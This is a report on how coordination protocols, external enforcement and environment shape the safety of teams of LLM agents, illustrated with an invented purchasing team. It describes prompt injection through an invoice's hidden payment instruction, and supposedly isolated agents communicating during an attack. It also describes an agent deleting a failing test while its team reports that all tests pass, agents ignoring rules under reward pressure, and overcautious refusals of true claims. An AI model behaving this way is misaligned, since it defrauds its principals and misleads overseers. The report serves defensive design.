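# Safety protocols for teams of LLM agents and how they depend on the environment

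## What agent teams, coordination protocols and environments are

An agent team is two or more AI agents whose outputs or actions affect one another's work. Every team works under a coordination protocol, the rules that set which agent plans, which messages each agent receives, what memory the agents share, who checks whom and who may act. Whether a team does harm depends on the protocol, the language models inside the agents, and the environment. The environment is everything else that affects the outcome, including the task and any outsiders who write to the team.

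The agents in this report are built on large language models (LLMs), programs that have learned from a vast body of text to predict the next word. This lets them produce answers, plans and computer code, but on its own an LLM produces only text. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes an LLM agent as an LLM plus "scaffolding", the software that turns the text into actions, feeds the results back and stores what the model will need later. An LLM agent works towards a goal in several steps, acting through tools such as a search engine, a database or a bank's payment system.

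*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu et al., 2025) formalizes this loop. At each step, the model chooses an action based on the history of what the agent has done and seen. The environment returns an observation, and the software adds the action and observation to the history. When the history grows longer than the model can read at once, the software cuts it. The agent's choice therefore depends only on the current history and what the model learned in training. A warning that reached only another agent doesn't affect that choice, nor does an early instruction that the software has cut.

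Organisations have practical reasons to build teams anyway. Reid and colleagues point out that departments automate separately and then find that their agents depend on one another. When the personnel agent takes on a new employee, for example, the IT agent has to open accounts and the finance agent has to set up pay. Separate agents can also work in parallel and specialise, and sometimes regulation or security requires the split. However, a single agent keeps the whole history in one place, whereas a team has to compress it into messages and loses some of it. Kim and colleagues call this a coordination tax.

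The running example is an invented purchasing team. Its planner reads a request, such as one to settle this week's invoices, and splits it into steps. One specialist compares each invoice with the order and the delivery note, while another looks up the supplier's contract and bank details. A coordinator collects their findings and writes a recommendation. The executor (in any team, the agent that carries out the action with real effects) reads the recommendation and either pays the invoice or leaves it. In *SwarmSafe-Delta*, Zhu (2026) ran experiments on a similar team of two specialists, a coordinator and an executor, with synthetic tasks that included procurement and payment.

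### The parts of a coordination protocol

*Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) divides the design of a team into roles, topology and memory. A discussion of safety also needs separate names for the checks and the rights to act.

Dividing work into roles narrows what each agent sees. The planner knows what a payment is for but cannot make it. An executor that receives the instruction to pay 4,200 dollars to a given account may not know the purpose, and may have no way to tell that the request began with a forged invoice. Hagag and colleagues describe this as fragmented responsibility for safety.

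Topology is the pattern of message routes between agents. In a star, every message passes through a central agent. In a chain, each agent hands its output to the next. In a mesh, every agent can write to every other. Five agents need four two-way routes for a star, four for a chain and ten for a mesh. A star depends on its central agent. A chain can lose a specialist's doubt at any hand-off, because a summary such as "supplier checked" leaves out the remark that the address looked odd. *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues, 2025), a conceptual paper without experiments, argues that dense networks speed up both coordination and the spread of errors, while sparse networks contain errors but make them harder for the group to correct.

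Memory can be private to each agent or shared, and it can last for one task or for months. If a specialist writes "bank details verified" into a shared file in March, the executor may still rely on that line in June, after the details have changed. *SoK* (Yang, Xu et al., 2026), a survey of 197 works on the security of agent teams, treats this as a separate source of risk, since stored text can influence agents again long after the exchange that produced it.

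A check is any point at which an agent, a person or a program examines another's work. Its effect depends on whether it is binding or advisory. If the coordinator can leave the supplier specialist's objection to a payment out of its recommendation, the objection can't block the payment. Yang and colleagues add that any check covers only what the checker can observe, and that it can prevent harm only if it comes before the effect is irreversible. A review of last week's transfers, for example, may find fraud only after the money has left.

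Rights to act are the part that designers most easily confuse with the others. *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separates three relations: who can deliver a message to whom, whose approval counts, and who can set off the action. Its example is a $100 expense claim that nobody has approved. An agent may pass on a signed approval without having the right to sign one. If the rule requires two signatures out of three, an attacker must control at least two signers to produce a valid approval. Even then, the money moves only if the executor requests the payment and the payment tool accepts the signatures.

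Zhu, Chen and colleagues turn this into a number, the authority cut, which is the size of the smallest group of signers that the rule accepts:

κ = min |*Q*|, taken over all groups *Q* whose joint signature authorises the action.

One required signature gives κ = 1, and two out of three gives κ = 2. These values are meaningful only if nobody can forge or share credentials, honest signers do not sign false claims that they cannot support, and the program that verifies the signatures cannot independently look up the truth. If both specialists in the purchasing team sign with one stored key, whoever steals that key can produce both signatures. A valid approval can still be wrong, because the signatures establish only who vouched for the claim.

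Adding agents does not necessarily make a team safer in this respect. *AuthorityLens* (2026) distinguishes authority replication, where a new agent can independently use a power that others already have, from authority separation, where several agents must act together. If the purchasing team adds a second executor and either executor can pay alone, a wrong payment can start with either one. Requiring both to agree adds a barrier to wrong payments, but a weak one if both run on the same model and make the same mistakes.

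### Coordination and transport

"Protocol" also has a narrower meaning in computing, where it refers to a technical standard for carrying messages. Agent2Agent (A2A) is one such transport protocol. Google launched it in April 2025, and its first stable version followed in March 2026, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026). Under A2A, each agent publishes a card that lists its abilities and address in a fixed format. Any other agent can look up the card, send that agent a task and receive the result, even if different companies built the two agents. A companion standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), connects agents to tools and data.

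A2A does not specify who should make decisions. Two companies can run their purchasing teams on the same version of it, one with a supervisor that must approve every payment and the other with five agents that can each pay without approval. A walkthrough published by the Agentic AI Foundation makes clear that the standard also does not cover what happens inside the remote agent, such as which tools it calls. Signed cards, which the stable version introduced, help establish which agent sent a message, but not whether that agent is allowed to approve a payment.

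*ProtocolBench* (Du, Su and colleagues, 2025) shows that one can change the transport protocol while keeping each team's workflow, prompts and topology the same. Switching among A2A and three rivals affected speed and recovery from crashes, so the choice of transport matters, but it is separate from the choice of coordination protocol. From here on, "protocol" without a qualifier means the coordination protocol.

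### The environment

In research on multi-agent systems, which is decades older than language models, the environment is the external context that agents perceive and react to. *Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark* (La Malfa et al., 2025) describes it along five dimensions: how much the agents can observe, how predictable it is, how far each state depends on earlier ones, whether it changes in steps or continuously, and how freely agents can alter it. Studying safety requires a somewhat broader definition. For example, a purchasing team's environment also includes the people who send it invoices, some of whom may be trying to steal from it, and the size of the loss if a payment goes wrong.

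Two features of the environment come up repeatedly in the debate over protocols. The first is interdependence, which is how much one agent's work depends on another's. It takes three forms. Pooled work consists of separate parts that add up, like the dishes guests bring to a shared meal. Sequential work passes from one agent to the next, as when one person washes the plates and another dries them. Reciprocal work requires agents to adjust to each other continually, as when two people carry a sofa down a staircase.

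Uncertainty is the gap between the information the team needs to do the task safely and the information it has. It differs from difficulty, since a long tax return is hard but involves little uncertainty when every receipt is at hand. Dinner for a guest who may have a nut allergy is easy to cook, but the cook doesn't know whether nuts are safe to use until they phone the guest.

In a team, it also matters which agent has the missing information. Zhu built two kinds of task around this. In one, the executor already has a safe option, such as a built-in check of the approval before payment, so it can act safely even if the coordinator's message never arrives. In the other, only an upstream agent can tell the executor where to look up the approval, so the executor cannot complete the check without that message.

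Three settings put the same purchasing team, with the same models and the same protocol, into different environments.

In the first setting, forty unrelated invoices arrive from suppliers the company has known for years. Each has its own purchase order and money set aside to pay it. The work is pooled across invoices but sequential within each one, which passes from the specialists to the coordinator to the executor. A mistake about one invoice affects at most that invoice.

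In the second, the invoices draw on a shared budget with 50,000 dollars left. One specialist approves an invoice for 28,000 because the budget covers it, and the other approves one for 31,000 for the same reason. Both have applied the budget rule correctly to the information they had. If the coordinator passes both approvals on and the executor pays, the company overspends by 9,000. The work is reciprocal because each approval changes what the other specialist may approve.

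In the third, a message announces that a known supplier has moved to a new bank. It may come from the supplier or from a thief, and the team needs outside information to find out which. One specialist may have access to an old contract with a phone number that would reach the real supplier. Passing that number to the executor helps it, but merely telling it that the new details are plausible may hinder it by adding confidence without information.

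### Why safety needs several measures

Researchers measure the safety of teams in different ways, and results on one measure cannot be converted into results on another. One measure, harmful-task completion, is the share of harmful requests that a team carries out in full. It applies when the person giving the instructions means harm, such as an employee who asks the team to pay an invented supplier. Hagag and colleagues sort each such case into one of four outcomes: the team refuses during planning, refuses during execution, takes some harmful actions without reaching the goal, or completes the task. Harmful-task completion does not count the third outcome, but a team that registers the invented supplier and then fails to pay it still leaves a false record that somebody could use later.

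A policy violation is an action that breaks a stated rule of the deployment, such as payment without approval, whether or not anyone intends harm. Zhu measures violations with pairs of small simulated worlds that are identical except for one fact, such as whether the approval exists. The executor picks one of three courses of action, a program replays that choice in both worlds, and the result is scored by fixed rules rather than by another language model. Zhu also measures safe completion, where the team finishes the task in the risky world without breaking the rule, and ordinary task success, where it finishes in the harmless world, in which no rule prevents it from doing so.

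The table shows how these definitions apply to an invoice. In the risky world, the approval is missing, but the team can still obtain it through the proper process.

| What the executor always does | Policy violation (risky world) | Safe completion (risky world) | Task success (harmless world) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pays at once | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Obtains or confirms approval, then pays | 0% | 100% | 100% |
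| Never acts | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The team that never acts has no violations, so on that measure alone it ties with the team that does the job properly. Almost anything that makes agents more hesitant to act will lower violations, and without the other columns a reader cannot tell whether a team is careful or just inactive. Since a safe completion excludes a violation, the shares of safe completions and violations in the risky world add up to at most 100%, and the rest are cases where the team did nothing or failed without a violation. Two teams that each violate policy in 5% of cases could safely complete 90% and 10% of cases, respectively.

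Error amplification is how many times more plain mistakes reach a team's final output than a single agent's. Kim and colleagues compute it as the team's failure rate divided by the failure rate of one agent on the same tasks. If one agent gets 20% of invoices wrong and the team gets 24% wrong, the factor is 1.2. A factor below 1 means that the team removes more errors than it adds. They also report a second figure under almost the same name, which uses records of the agents' output to estimate how much extra work coordination failures cause. The first figure is about 1.1–1.3 and the second about 4–17, so a claim that teams multiply errors seventeenfold is based on the second and does not mean that teams give seventeen times as many wrong answers. Neither figure measures how much harm a failure does, so a misplaced cent and a payment to a thief both count as one failed task.

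### Safe agents, unsafe teams

The overspent budget shows why testing each agent alone is not enough, since both specialists would pass. Reid and colleagues make the general point that a group of agents can be unsafe even if each agent is safe. Bisconti and colleagues reach the same conclusion about alignment, which means that a model pursues what its makers intend.

Some failures in a team don't result from its agents interacting. Yang and colleagues propose identifying these by removing the interaction and checking whether the failure remains. A specialist that misreads a forged invoice would also misread it alone, so interaction didn't cause that failure. The overspend does result from interaction, because it disappears if one specialist works alone and subtracts each approval from the budget before the next. Interaction can also help, since several agents that vote may correct one agent's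 mistake. Yang and colleagues accept that the same architecture may raise risk under some conditions and reduce it under others. Hagag and colleagues compared thirteen configurations and found none that was safer everywhere.

Kim and colleagues represent an agent system with four parts: the agents, the environment, the topology and the policy that directs the agents' work. For protocol safety, the question is whether a topology and policy that are safe in one environment stay safe when only the environment changes, as it does between the three purchasing settings.

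There are four main views on what to rely on to keep agent teams safe, and a builder can combine them. The first is that every team should have the same standard structure, in which a supervisor receives the work and checks it before anything takes effect. The second is that safety should rest on fixed limits that ordinary software enforces outside the agents. For example, a payment tool might reject any transfer without two valid signatures, regardless of what the agents have said to one another. The third is that the protocol should depend on how interdependent and uncertain the work is. This view draws on contingency theory, a strand of organisation research which holds that the best structure depends on the task and its surroundings. The fourth and most sceptical view is that no such rule carries over reliably from one deployment to the next, so each deployment needs its own test.

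## The case for one standard structure with a supervisor that checks the work

The simplest way to organise agent teams is to give them all the same supervised structure. The supervisor, which developers also call a manager or an orchestrator, divides up the work and checks it. The other agents exchange messages only with the supervisor, so the message routes form a star. In the purchasing team, the supervisor would take over the jobs of the planner and the coordinator, and the executor would pay an invoice only after the supervisor had approved it.

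Many developers already build teams this way. *Recognize Your Orchestrator* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls it the standard arrangement for general-purpose applications. *Mozi* (2026), a system for drug discovery, has a supervisor that plans the work and monitors constraints, and separate workers for research and computation. Its designers chose this over a flat team to keep runs on course, but they also wrote code that limits which tools each worker can call.

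### What a supervisor can add

The best argument for a supervisor is that it can have information the specialists lack. In the shared-budget setting, neither specialist can prevent the overspend by working more carefully, because neither has access to the amount the other has approved. A supervisor that receives both approvals before any money moves can add them up and hold one back.

This works only while the supervisor can take in everything it receives. *POIROT* (2026), a method for finding which agent caused a failure, starts from the problem that a single evaluator must hold the team's complete history, which in long sessions can exceed what a model can read at once. A supervisor can read summaries instead, but then it depends on the workers to include the facts that matter.

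A supervisor might also stop mistakes before other agents build on them. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied 95 failed multi-agent runs in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*. The original error typically came less than a fifth of the way through a run. In 68 of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, but agents acted on that evidence in only seven of these. In one case, a verifier noted that some distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms in question as verified. Wang and colleagues estimate that an independent judge reading the neglected evidence could have reached 74% of the failures, more than any of the other ten kinds of control they considered.

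They did not rerun the teams with such a judge, and an LLM did the annotation without a human check, so the 74% is an informed guess about what would have helped. It is also awkward evidence for supervisors, because 88 of the 95 runs came from teams that already had an orchestrator or a manager. The data support adding a checker whose job is to read the evidence, but give little reason to expect that an agent busy with planning will do it.

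The remaining argument is accountability. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) separates which agent caused an outcome from who authorised it. Investigators may fail to find a cause because the record is incomplete, because the decisive step is hard to identify, or because no step was decisive and the harm came from several individually reasonable actions. The overspend is an example of the last case. If a supervisor has an explicit duty to check the total, its approval becomes the decisive step. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), a benchmark for tracing failures, attributes a failure to the verifier when the verifier was responsible for catching the error and missed it.

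That helps a company know where to look, but it doesn't mean the supervisor could have caught the problem. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) points out that an orchestrator has nominal authority over its workers but only a limited view of their reasoning. If a specialist writes "supplier checked", the supervisor may not be able to tell how the check was done. Because the supervisor is a program, the people who deployed it still have to answer for the loss.

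### Experiments with faulty workers

The main experimental support for hierarchy comes from *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), which put one faulty agent into each team and measured how much the team's results suffered. It used two methods to create the faults. AutoTransform rewrites an agent's instructions so that it keeps doing its job but slips in errors that the others are unlikely to notice. AutoInject leaves the agent unchanged and corrupts its messages before they reach the others, by default altering a fifth of the lines or sentences in each message. The healthy agents were not told that one agent was faulty.

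The experiments covered six existing systems, two for each of three structures. Linear teams are chains, flat teams are meshes, and hierarchical teams have a higher-level agent, such as a judge, above workers who can also talk among themselves. The tasks were writing short Python programs, solving arithmetic questions with hidden traps, translating ambiguous sentences and judging which of two chatbot answers was better. When errors were introduced, hierarchical teams lost about 5.5 points on a 100-point scale, flat teams 10.5 and linear teams 23.7. The order was the same for both models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, and for both ways of introducing errors.

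Those models are now several generations old, so the figures are mostly of historical interest. The design also doesn't rule out explanations other than hierarchy. In one of the hierarchical systems, two agents debate and a judge decides, so the judge can still choose a sound answer if one debater is faulty. In one of the linear systems, the faulty agent was the engineer who wrote the code. Huang and colleagues credit the higher-level agent's access to several versions of the answer, which may have mattered as much as the judge's authority. Injected errors even raised the scores of both hierarchical systems on some tasks, perhaps by breaking a debate out of a loop. These gains make the systems' average loss look smaller. The paper's conclusion also gives different losses for hierarchical teams, 12.1% and 9.2% under the two methods, so the ranking is safer to rely on than the exact gaps.

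Two smaller results from the same work matter more for the choice of a default. In the main tests, the faulty agent was always a worker. When Huang and colleagues made the agent that hands out tasks faulty instead, results got worse. One system scored 22.0 on code with a faulty product manager and 26.8 with a faulty coder. The second result suggests that a team can have effective checks without a hierarchy. Huang and colleagues took a linear team with no one in charge, added an Inspector, an extra agent that reads and corrects every message, and told all the agents to challenge one another's work. With a faulty coder, the team's score rose from 43.3 to 75.0, compared with 76.2 with no faulty agent.

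### How much a checker is worth

Suppose, for illustration, that a task has ten steps and each goes wrong 5% of the time. All ten go right with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so about 40% of runs contain at least one error. If a supervisor catches and corrects 80% of errors, the error rate per step falls to 1%, and the share of runs with at least one error falls to 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%.

However, a supervisor also makes the plan. Let *s* be the probability that its plan is wrong in a way that ruins the whole run, for example because it sends the specialists to check the wrong supplier. A run succeeds only if the plan is right and no error slips past the checks:

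P(failure) = 1 − (1 − *s*) × 0.99¹⁰

This equals the original 40% when 1 − *s* = 0.95¹⁰ / 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.66, which means that *s* is about 34%. If the supervisor's plans are wrong more often than that, the team would do better without it. For *n* steps, an error rate *e* and a catch rate *c*, the break-even point is

*s*\* = 1 − [(1 − *e*) / (1 − *e*(1 − *c*))]ⁿ

The comparison assumes that the team without a supervisor starts from a sound plan. If that team's plan is also wrong in 10% of runs, the supervisor's plan can be wrong in up to 40% before the advantage disappears.

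The calculation behind the 34% limit assumes that errors at different steps are independent and that the checker has the same 80% chance of catching every error, whatever caused it. It also assumes that a bad plan is unrelated to the worker's errors and to whether the checker catches them, and that the checker never spoils a correct step. The table shows the effect of changing some of the inputs.

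| Illustrative case | Runs that fail without a checker | Runs that fail with a checker and a sound plan | Break-even *s* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ten independent steps, 80% of errors caught | 40% | 10% | 34% |
| Same, but only 40% caught | 40% | 26% | 19% |
| Three independent steps, 80% caught | 14% | 3% | 12% |
| One shared mistake spoils all ten steps in 5% of runs, 80% caught | 5% | 1% | 4% |

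In the last row, errors are perfectly correlated across steps, as when every step relies on the same misread contract. The checker then has far fewer failed runs to prevent, and a supervisor whose plans are wrong even 5% of the time makes the team worse. Short tasks have a similar effect.

A different problem is that the checker's errors can be correlated with the worker's, which lowers the catch rate. There is good evidence for this correlation. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong, they often gave the same wrong answer. Two closely related Llama models did so 97% of the time on one set of benchmarks. Agreement was higher between models from the same developer and between more accurate models. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested checking directly by having six models judge wrong answers to questions about medical images,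 without telling them which model had produced each answer. The odds of accepting a wrong answer were higher when it was the checker's own. A purchasing team that runs its supervisor and specialists on one model should therefore expect a lower catch rate than tests on other models' mistakes would suggest.

The catch rate also depends on the kind of mistake. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that omissions were the hardest errors for models to detect in a chain of reasoning, because the checker has to notice that something is missing. A recommendation that leaves out the supplier's odd new address is one such omission. *Variation in Verification* (2025), which paired 15 checkers with 15 answering models, found that weak models make more surface errors, such as self-contradictions, that help a checker reject their answers, so the fewer mistakes that better workers make are harder to catch.

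A team can also catch an error without correcting it. In the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, an agent or a tool flagged something wrong in 29 cases, and none of the responses fully removed the error. Typically, the team's new plan changed the next action but kept the false belief behind it. These cases come only from failed runs, so they would not include successful repairs in other runs. Still, if a checker flags 80% of errors and the team repairs half of those, only 40% are corrected, and the second row of the table applies.

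*Recognize Your Orchestrator* attributes a substantial majority of task failures to the orchestrator and only 32.4% to individual workers, across four kinds of team. These shares don't show how often orchestrators fail, so they aren't enough to reject hierarchy. In the ten-step example, a supervisor with a failure rate *s* of 17% would cause about two-thirds of all failures, but the team would fail in only 25% of runs instead of 40%.

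Measuring *s* in a real deployment may be difficult. A company can count misread invoices fairly easily, but it may not notice that its agents have answered the wrong question. *SemaClaw* (2026) notes that an orchestrator's errors reach all the workers below it before anyone can detect them. According to *OrchestraBench* (2026), such failures are often silent because a task sent to the wrong agent still produces a plausible answer. Wang and colleagues found ten failed runs of one system in which the manager had given its group a garbled or substituted task, so the workers never saw the real question.

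### Whether supervised teams do better work

Comparisons of whole systems can't show what authority contributes, since the systems differ in many other ways. *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand, 2026) tried to isolate the effect of authority. Its teams, each with a researcher, an analyst, a writer, a critic and a manager, wrote business reports about laptops from product listings and customer reviews. In the hierarchical version, the manager could reject a worker's output and order a revision, at most twice per report. In the flat version, the manager could only comment on the work and pass it along. Both versions covered the same 43 laptops, with the same models in the same roles.

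A panel of five LLM judges rated the flat teams' reports higher than the hierarchical teams' on utility, which covered practical advice, analysis of causes and strategic depth. The averages were 4.72 and 4.62 out of 5, a small but fairly consistent difference (0.42 standard deviations of the paired differences, p = 0.009). The hierarchical teams used 51.5% more tokens. The two kinds of team restated product specifications equally accurately, but 85 of the 86 reports got every specification right, so a supervisor had almost no specification errors to fix.

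The difference arose during revision. Before that, the hierarchical writer's report was statistically indistinguishable from the flat team's. When ordered to revise, the writer kept most of the text and added qualifications, and the finished hierarchical reports contained 53% more words such as "may" and "could". Agachan and colleagues conclude that a manager's authority helps when the manager can verify something and does harm when it can only offer an opinion. The experiment supports the claim about harm better than the claim about help, because it never gave the manager a checkable error to catch. The judges also disagreed considerably about absolute scores, and two human raters who compared 20 pairs preferred the flat report in 54% of their choices, which is too close to even to confirm the result.

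*Can Lessons From Human Teams Be Applied to Multi-Agent Systems?* (Muralidharan, Kwak and An, 2025) found a similar advantage for flat teams on short questions. The flat teams debated for two to four rounds and then voted, while in the hierarchical teams a leader gave instructions and could overrule the majority. Flat teams scored 5.26 points higher on average. The difference was significant on two tests of common sense and strategic reasoning, but not on two tests of social understanding. All the models were small, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and Muralidharan and colleagues accept that hierarchy may suit longer tasks that divide into clear parts. A purchasing team's work looks more like those longer tasks than like short questions.

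By contrast, *OrgAgent* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) organised agents like a company, with one layer for planning, one for drafting and review, and one for the final answer. This beat a flat team in seven of nine combinations of model and task and used 46–79% fewer tokens. The hierarchy saved work because its planners decided how many agents each question needed, whereas the hierarchical teams in the laptop experiment had the same five roles as the flat ones and did extra revisions. The 50% overhead of hierarchy therefore applies to one particular power to send work back, not to supervision in general. *OrgAgent* changed planning, routing and final checks together, so its results don't isolate the effect of each.

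### Why good work is not yet safe work

These experiments scored answers, translations, code and reports, but did not measure safety. They included no harmful requests, no messages from a thief and no payments to reverse. A recommendation could score well on quality and still lead to paying a forged invoice. The hedging that made the laptop reports less useful might be valuable in a payment recommendation, if a warning that the bank details may be false makes the executor stop. Agachan and colleagues acknowledge that their word count doesn't distinguish justified doubt from evasion. *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026) found that software which helped agents complete more tasks did not consistently make them safer. The quality results therefore don't refute the safety case for a supervisor, and Huang and colleagues' results don't establish it.

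*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) addresses the question more directly. Teams were asked to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions set a safety goal of catching at least 95% of cases and a business goal of keeping the average cost below 1,000 dollars per patient. No program could meet both goals, so the results show which one the agents gave up. Each team had a manager and eight coders who could not message one another, and was compared with a single agent that used the same model and did the whole job.

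With the three most capable models, the supervised teams did much worse on safety than single agents. The share of sepsis cases caught by the team's program was about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's with Anthropic's Mythos Preview, and about 35 points lower with Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6. With two less capable models, the gap was 5 points or less. Letting the manager review and reject each coder's work did not reliably help, even with instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which agents kept to their own part of the program and were less likely to test the whole or fix a danger they had noticed.

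The teams did best when the manager wrote down the safety requirements before dividing the work and one coder was responsible for the safety of the finished program, with the power to change any part of it. Together, these measures brought the teams back to the single agent's level. The study had no team without a manager, so it can't show that removing the manager would be safer. *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders* (2026) compared teams under a hidden orchestrator with flat teams and found more protective language in the flat teams, but it measured this with keyword counts, which are weak evidence of what agents would do.

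A builder choosing a default therefore has better reason to add particular checks than to add a supervisor as such. The purchasing team needs some agent or program that checks every approval against the shared budget. A supervisor can do this if it has specific records to compare, such as the bank details already on file, and if its instructions make it responsible for confirming that the payment is safe as well as that the work is finished. Its approval would still be one model's judgement, and a forged letter that fools both specialists may well fool a supervisor that runs on the same model.

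## The case for fixed limits enforced outside the agents

Ordinary software can also protect a team by enforcing a boundary around it, without relying on the agents' judgement, including the supervisor's. On this view, the boundary is the universal part of safety because it can stay the same whether the agents form a star, a chain or a mesh.

The boundary combines three principles from computer security. Least privilege means giving each agent only the access its job requires, so the specialist that reads invoices cannot make payments. Isolation means keeping the parts of a system apart except at chosen points of contact. Complete mediation means every consequential action must pass a check, with no other route to the same result.

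In *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026) describe five boundaries where isolation can fail: between an agent and its user, its tools, its actions, other agents and outside content. They argue that attacks that look unrelated often share a cause, such as text from a web page or another agent that should only inform an agent but ends up directing it. They want the software to enforce these boundaries, because an agent told to ignore such text may still obey it. Isolation can also fail in practice. METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated agents had communicated with one another in the July attack on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

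### One payment from proposal to execution

Suppose the purchasing team receives an invoice for 4,200 dollars with a hidden instruction for AI systems to pay immediately. The specialist agent that reads it may obey, but under least privilege it has no payment tool, so the worst it can do is mislead the other agents with a bad recommendation. That can still lead to a theft if the later steps fail.

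If the coordinator recommends payment and the signers approve, the executor sends a request to the payment tool. The request has fixed fields for the invoice number, amount and account, because a program can compare fields but cannot reliably judge a paragraph of reasons. The tool then tests the approval. In the notation of Zhu and colleagues, slightly simplified, the test is

accept(*π*) = bound(*π*) ∧ fresh(*π*) ∧ (*S*(*π*) includes a sufficient group of signers)

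where *π* is the proof of approval, *S*(*π*) is the set of signers with genuine signatures on it, and ∧ means "and".

Each part of the test stops a different failure. The signatures are bound to one action, so the test fails if the coordinator changes the account number after the signers have approved the payment, or attaches an approval given for another invoice. The freshness condition stops the team from reusing a March approval in June. The last condition stops one signer from approving a payment alone where the rule requires two, even by signing twice, because the tool counts each signer once.

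These conditions would still allow the overspend in the shared-budget setting, since both approvals are genuine. To prevent it, the tool also needs the current balance. After it accepts the payment of 28,000 dollars, 22,000 remain, and it rejects the request for 31,000. It has to check the balance and subtract the payment in one uninterrupted step. Otherwise, it could check two simultaneous requests against the same 50,000 dollars and accept both.

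The tool must also be the only way to move money. If the executor can find the bank password in a shared file and log in to the bank's website, it can pay without any of these checks.

Even then, a forged letter that convinces both signers gets past every check, and the tool pays the thief.

### Requests and completed actions

In October 2026, Zhu and colleagues tested speaking, authorising and acting separately. As in *SwarmSafe-Delta*, the synthetic tasks came in pairs that differed in one fact, in this case whether the claim in the message the executor received was true. The two versions looked identical to the executor, so the experiments could measure how much it relied on claims but not how well it spotted false ones.

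One experiment with 48 tasks gave each of four models 240 cases in which a false claim came with an invalid proof. The table separates what the executor requested from what the tool carried out.

| Model | Executor requested the action | Tool carried it out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.8% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% | 0% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 52.1% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 54.2% | 0% |

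All four models scored zero in the last column because the tool rejects invalid proofs by construction. Any other model would too, as long as the tool works and every request goes through it. The requests are more informative about the models. With Nemotron and Llama, the tool was all that prevented an unauthorised action in more than half of the cases. A company that counted only completed actions would have thought all four models equally safe.

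After each of 257 rejections, the executor received an up-to-date record of the facts and chose a safe step, such as asking for confirmation. A rejection can therefore lead a team back to useful work if it comes with new information. The experiment doesn't show what the models would have done after a rejection without new information.

The protection ends when an attacker controls enough signers to satisfy the rule. Zhu and colleagues tested this with Llama on 80 tasks, under rules that required one signer, two named signers or any two out of three. False claims always led to an action when the attacker controlled enough signers, and never did otherwise. This confirms that the mechanism works as designed, but it is limited evidence about other models. Claude and Nemotron failed an entry test that depended partly on their behaviour, so the test may have excluded models that are more reluctant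 to act.

An earlier experiment suggests that such reluctance can also block nearly all legitimate work. When one compromised signer was enough for a valid proof, Claude requested the action for 40% of false claims. When a proof needed any two of three signers and two were compromised, it did so for only 3.3%. But under that rule it also requested the action for just 0.8% of true claims.

The study gives some support to treating the boundary and the team's structure as separate questions. The route a message takes to the executor seems to matter mainly because agents along it can change the message. When the message stayed the same and only the route changed, none of 27 comparisons showed a reliable difference of at least ten percentage points, the study's criterion for a large effect. When agents along the route could rewrite the message, the results depended on the model. In one setting,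 the rate of false actions was 33 points lower under one layout than another with GPT-5.4, but about 7 points higher with Llama.

### How a rule gets lost between agents

Safety rules, like messages, can get lost when one agent summarises work for another. Suppose a user asks a team to repair a login program and forbids it to delete files outside that part of the code. One agent summarises the remaining work as cleaning up irrelevant files. Another then deletes a failing test, and the team reports that all tests pass. The rule is still in the original instructions, but it did not prevent the deletion. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) call this constraint drift in *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted*.

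Poor summaries are only one cause of failure. Permission to read a file can become permission to edit it when one agent delegates to another. Private data can leak through an internal message that nobody inspects. A log may record that a file disappeared but not who allowed it. A team trained with rewards for finishing work may also learn to ignore rules that get in the way.

Li and colleagues propose keeping each critical rule outside the conversation, as a signed record with a version number, a scope, an expiry date and a test that a program can run. Suppose the purchasing manager adds a rule at noon that no payment may go to a new account until somebody has telephoned the supplier. An executor still working from the morning's summary has not seen this rule, but the program blocks its request because it refers to an outdated version of the rules. If the version is current, the program also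 checks that the executor's permission covers the payment and that the required evidence, here a record of the call, is present.

Li and colleagues replayed 4,979 recorded runs from AgentLeak, a privacy benchmark with tasks from healthcare, finance, law and business, to see what checks between agents could catch. Without protection, private information leaked inside the team, through messages or shared memory, in 68.8% of runs. Filtering the final answer reduced leaks in the answer from 27.2% to 2.9% but left internal leaks unchanged. Also checking each internal message and memory entry reduced internal leaks to 4.6%.

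This is good evidence against checking only the final answer. It is weaker evidence for constraint drift, because the replay didn't separate leaks that began with a lost rule from other leaks. The agents also never had to continue without the information the checks removed, so the effect on a live team could be different.

The results of the replay also depended heavily on how the rule was written. On held-out runs, the strictest policy removed all the forbidden information from the records, but also everything the team was allowed to include in its answers. A policy that distinguished between individual fields kept all the permitted information and let through forbidden information at a rate of 1.7%. Somebody has to specify which fields are private for which task, and some instructions, such as "Be careful with this data", are hard to specify because they have no obvious test. Li and colleagues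 would formalise only the part of a rule that decides whether a critical action may go ahead, and leave the rest to written policy or a person.

### Written prohibitions and enforced penalties

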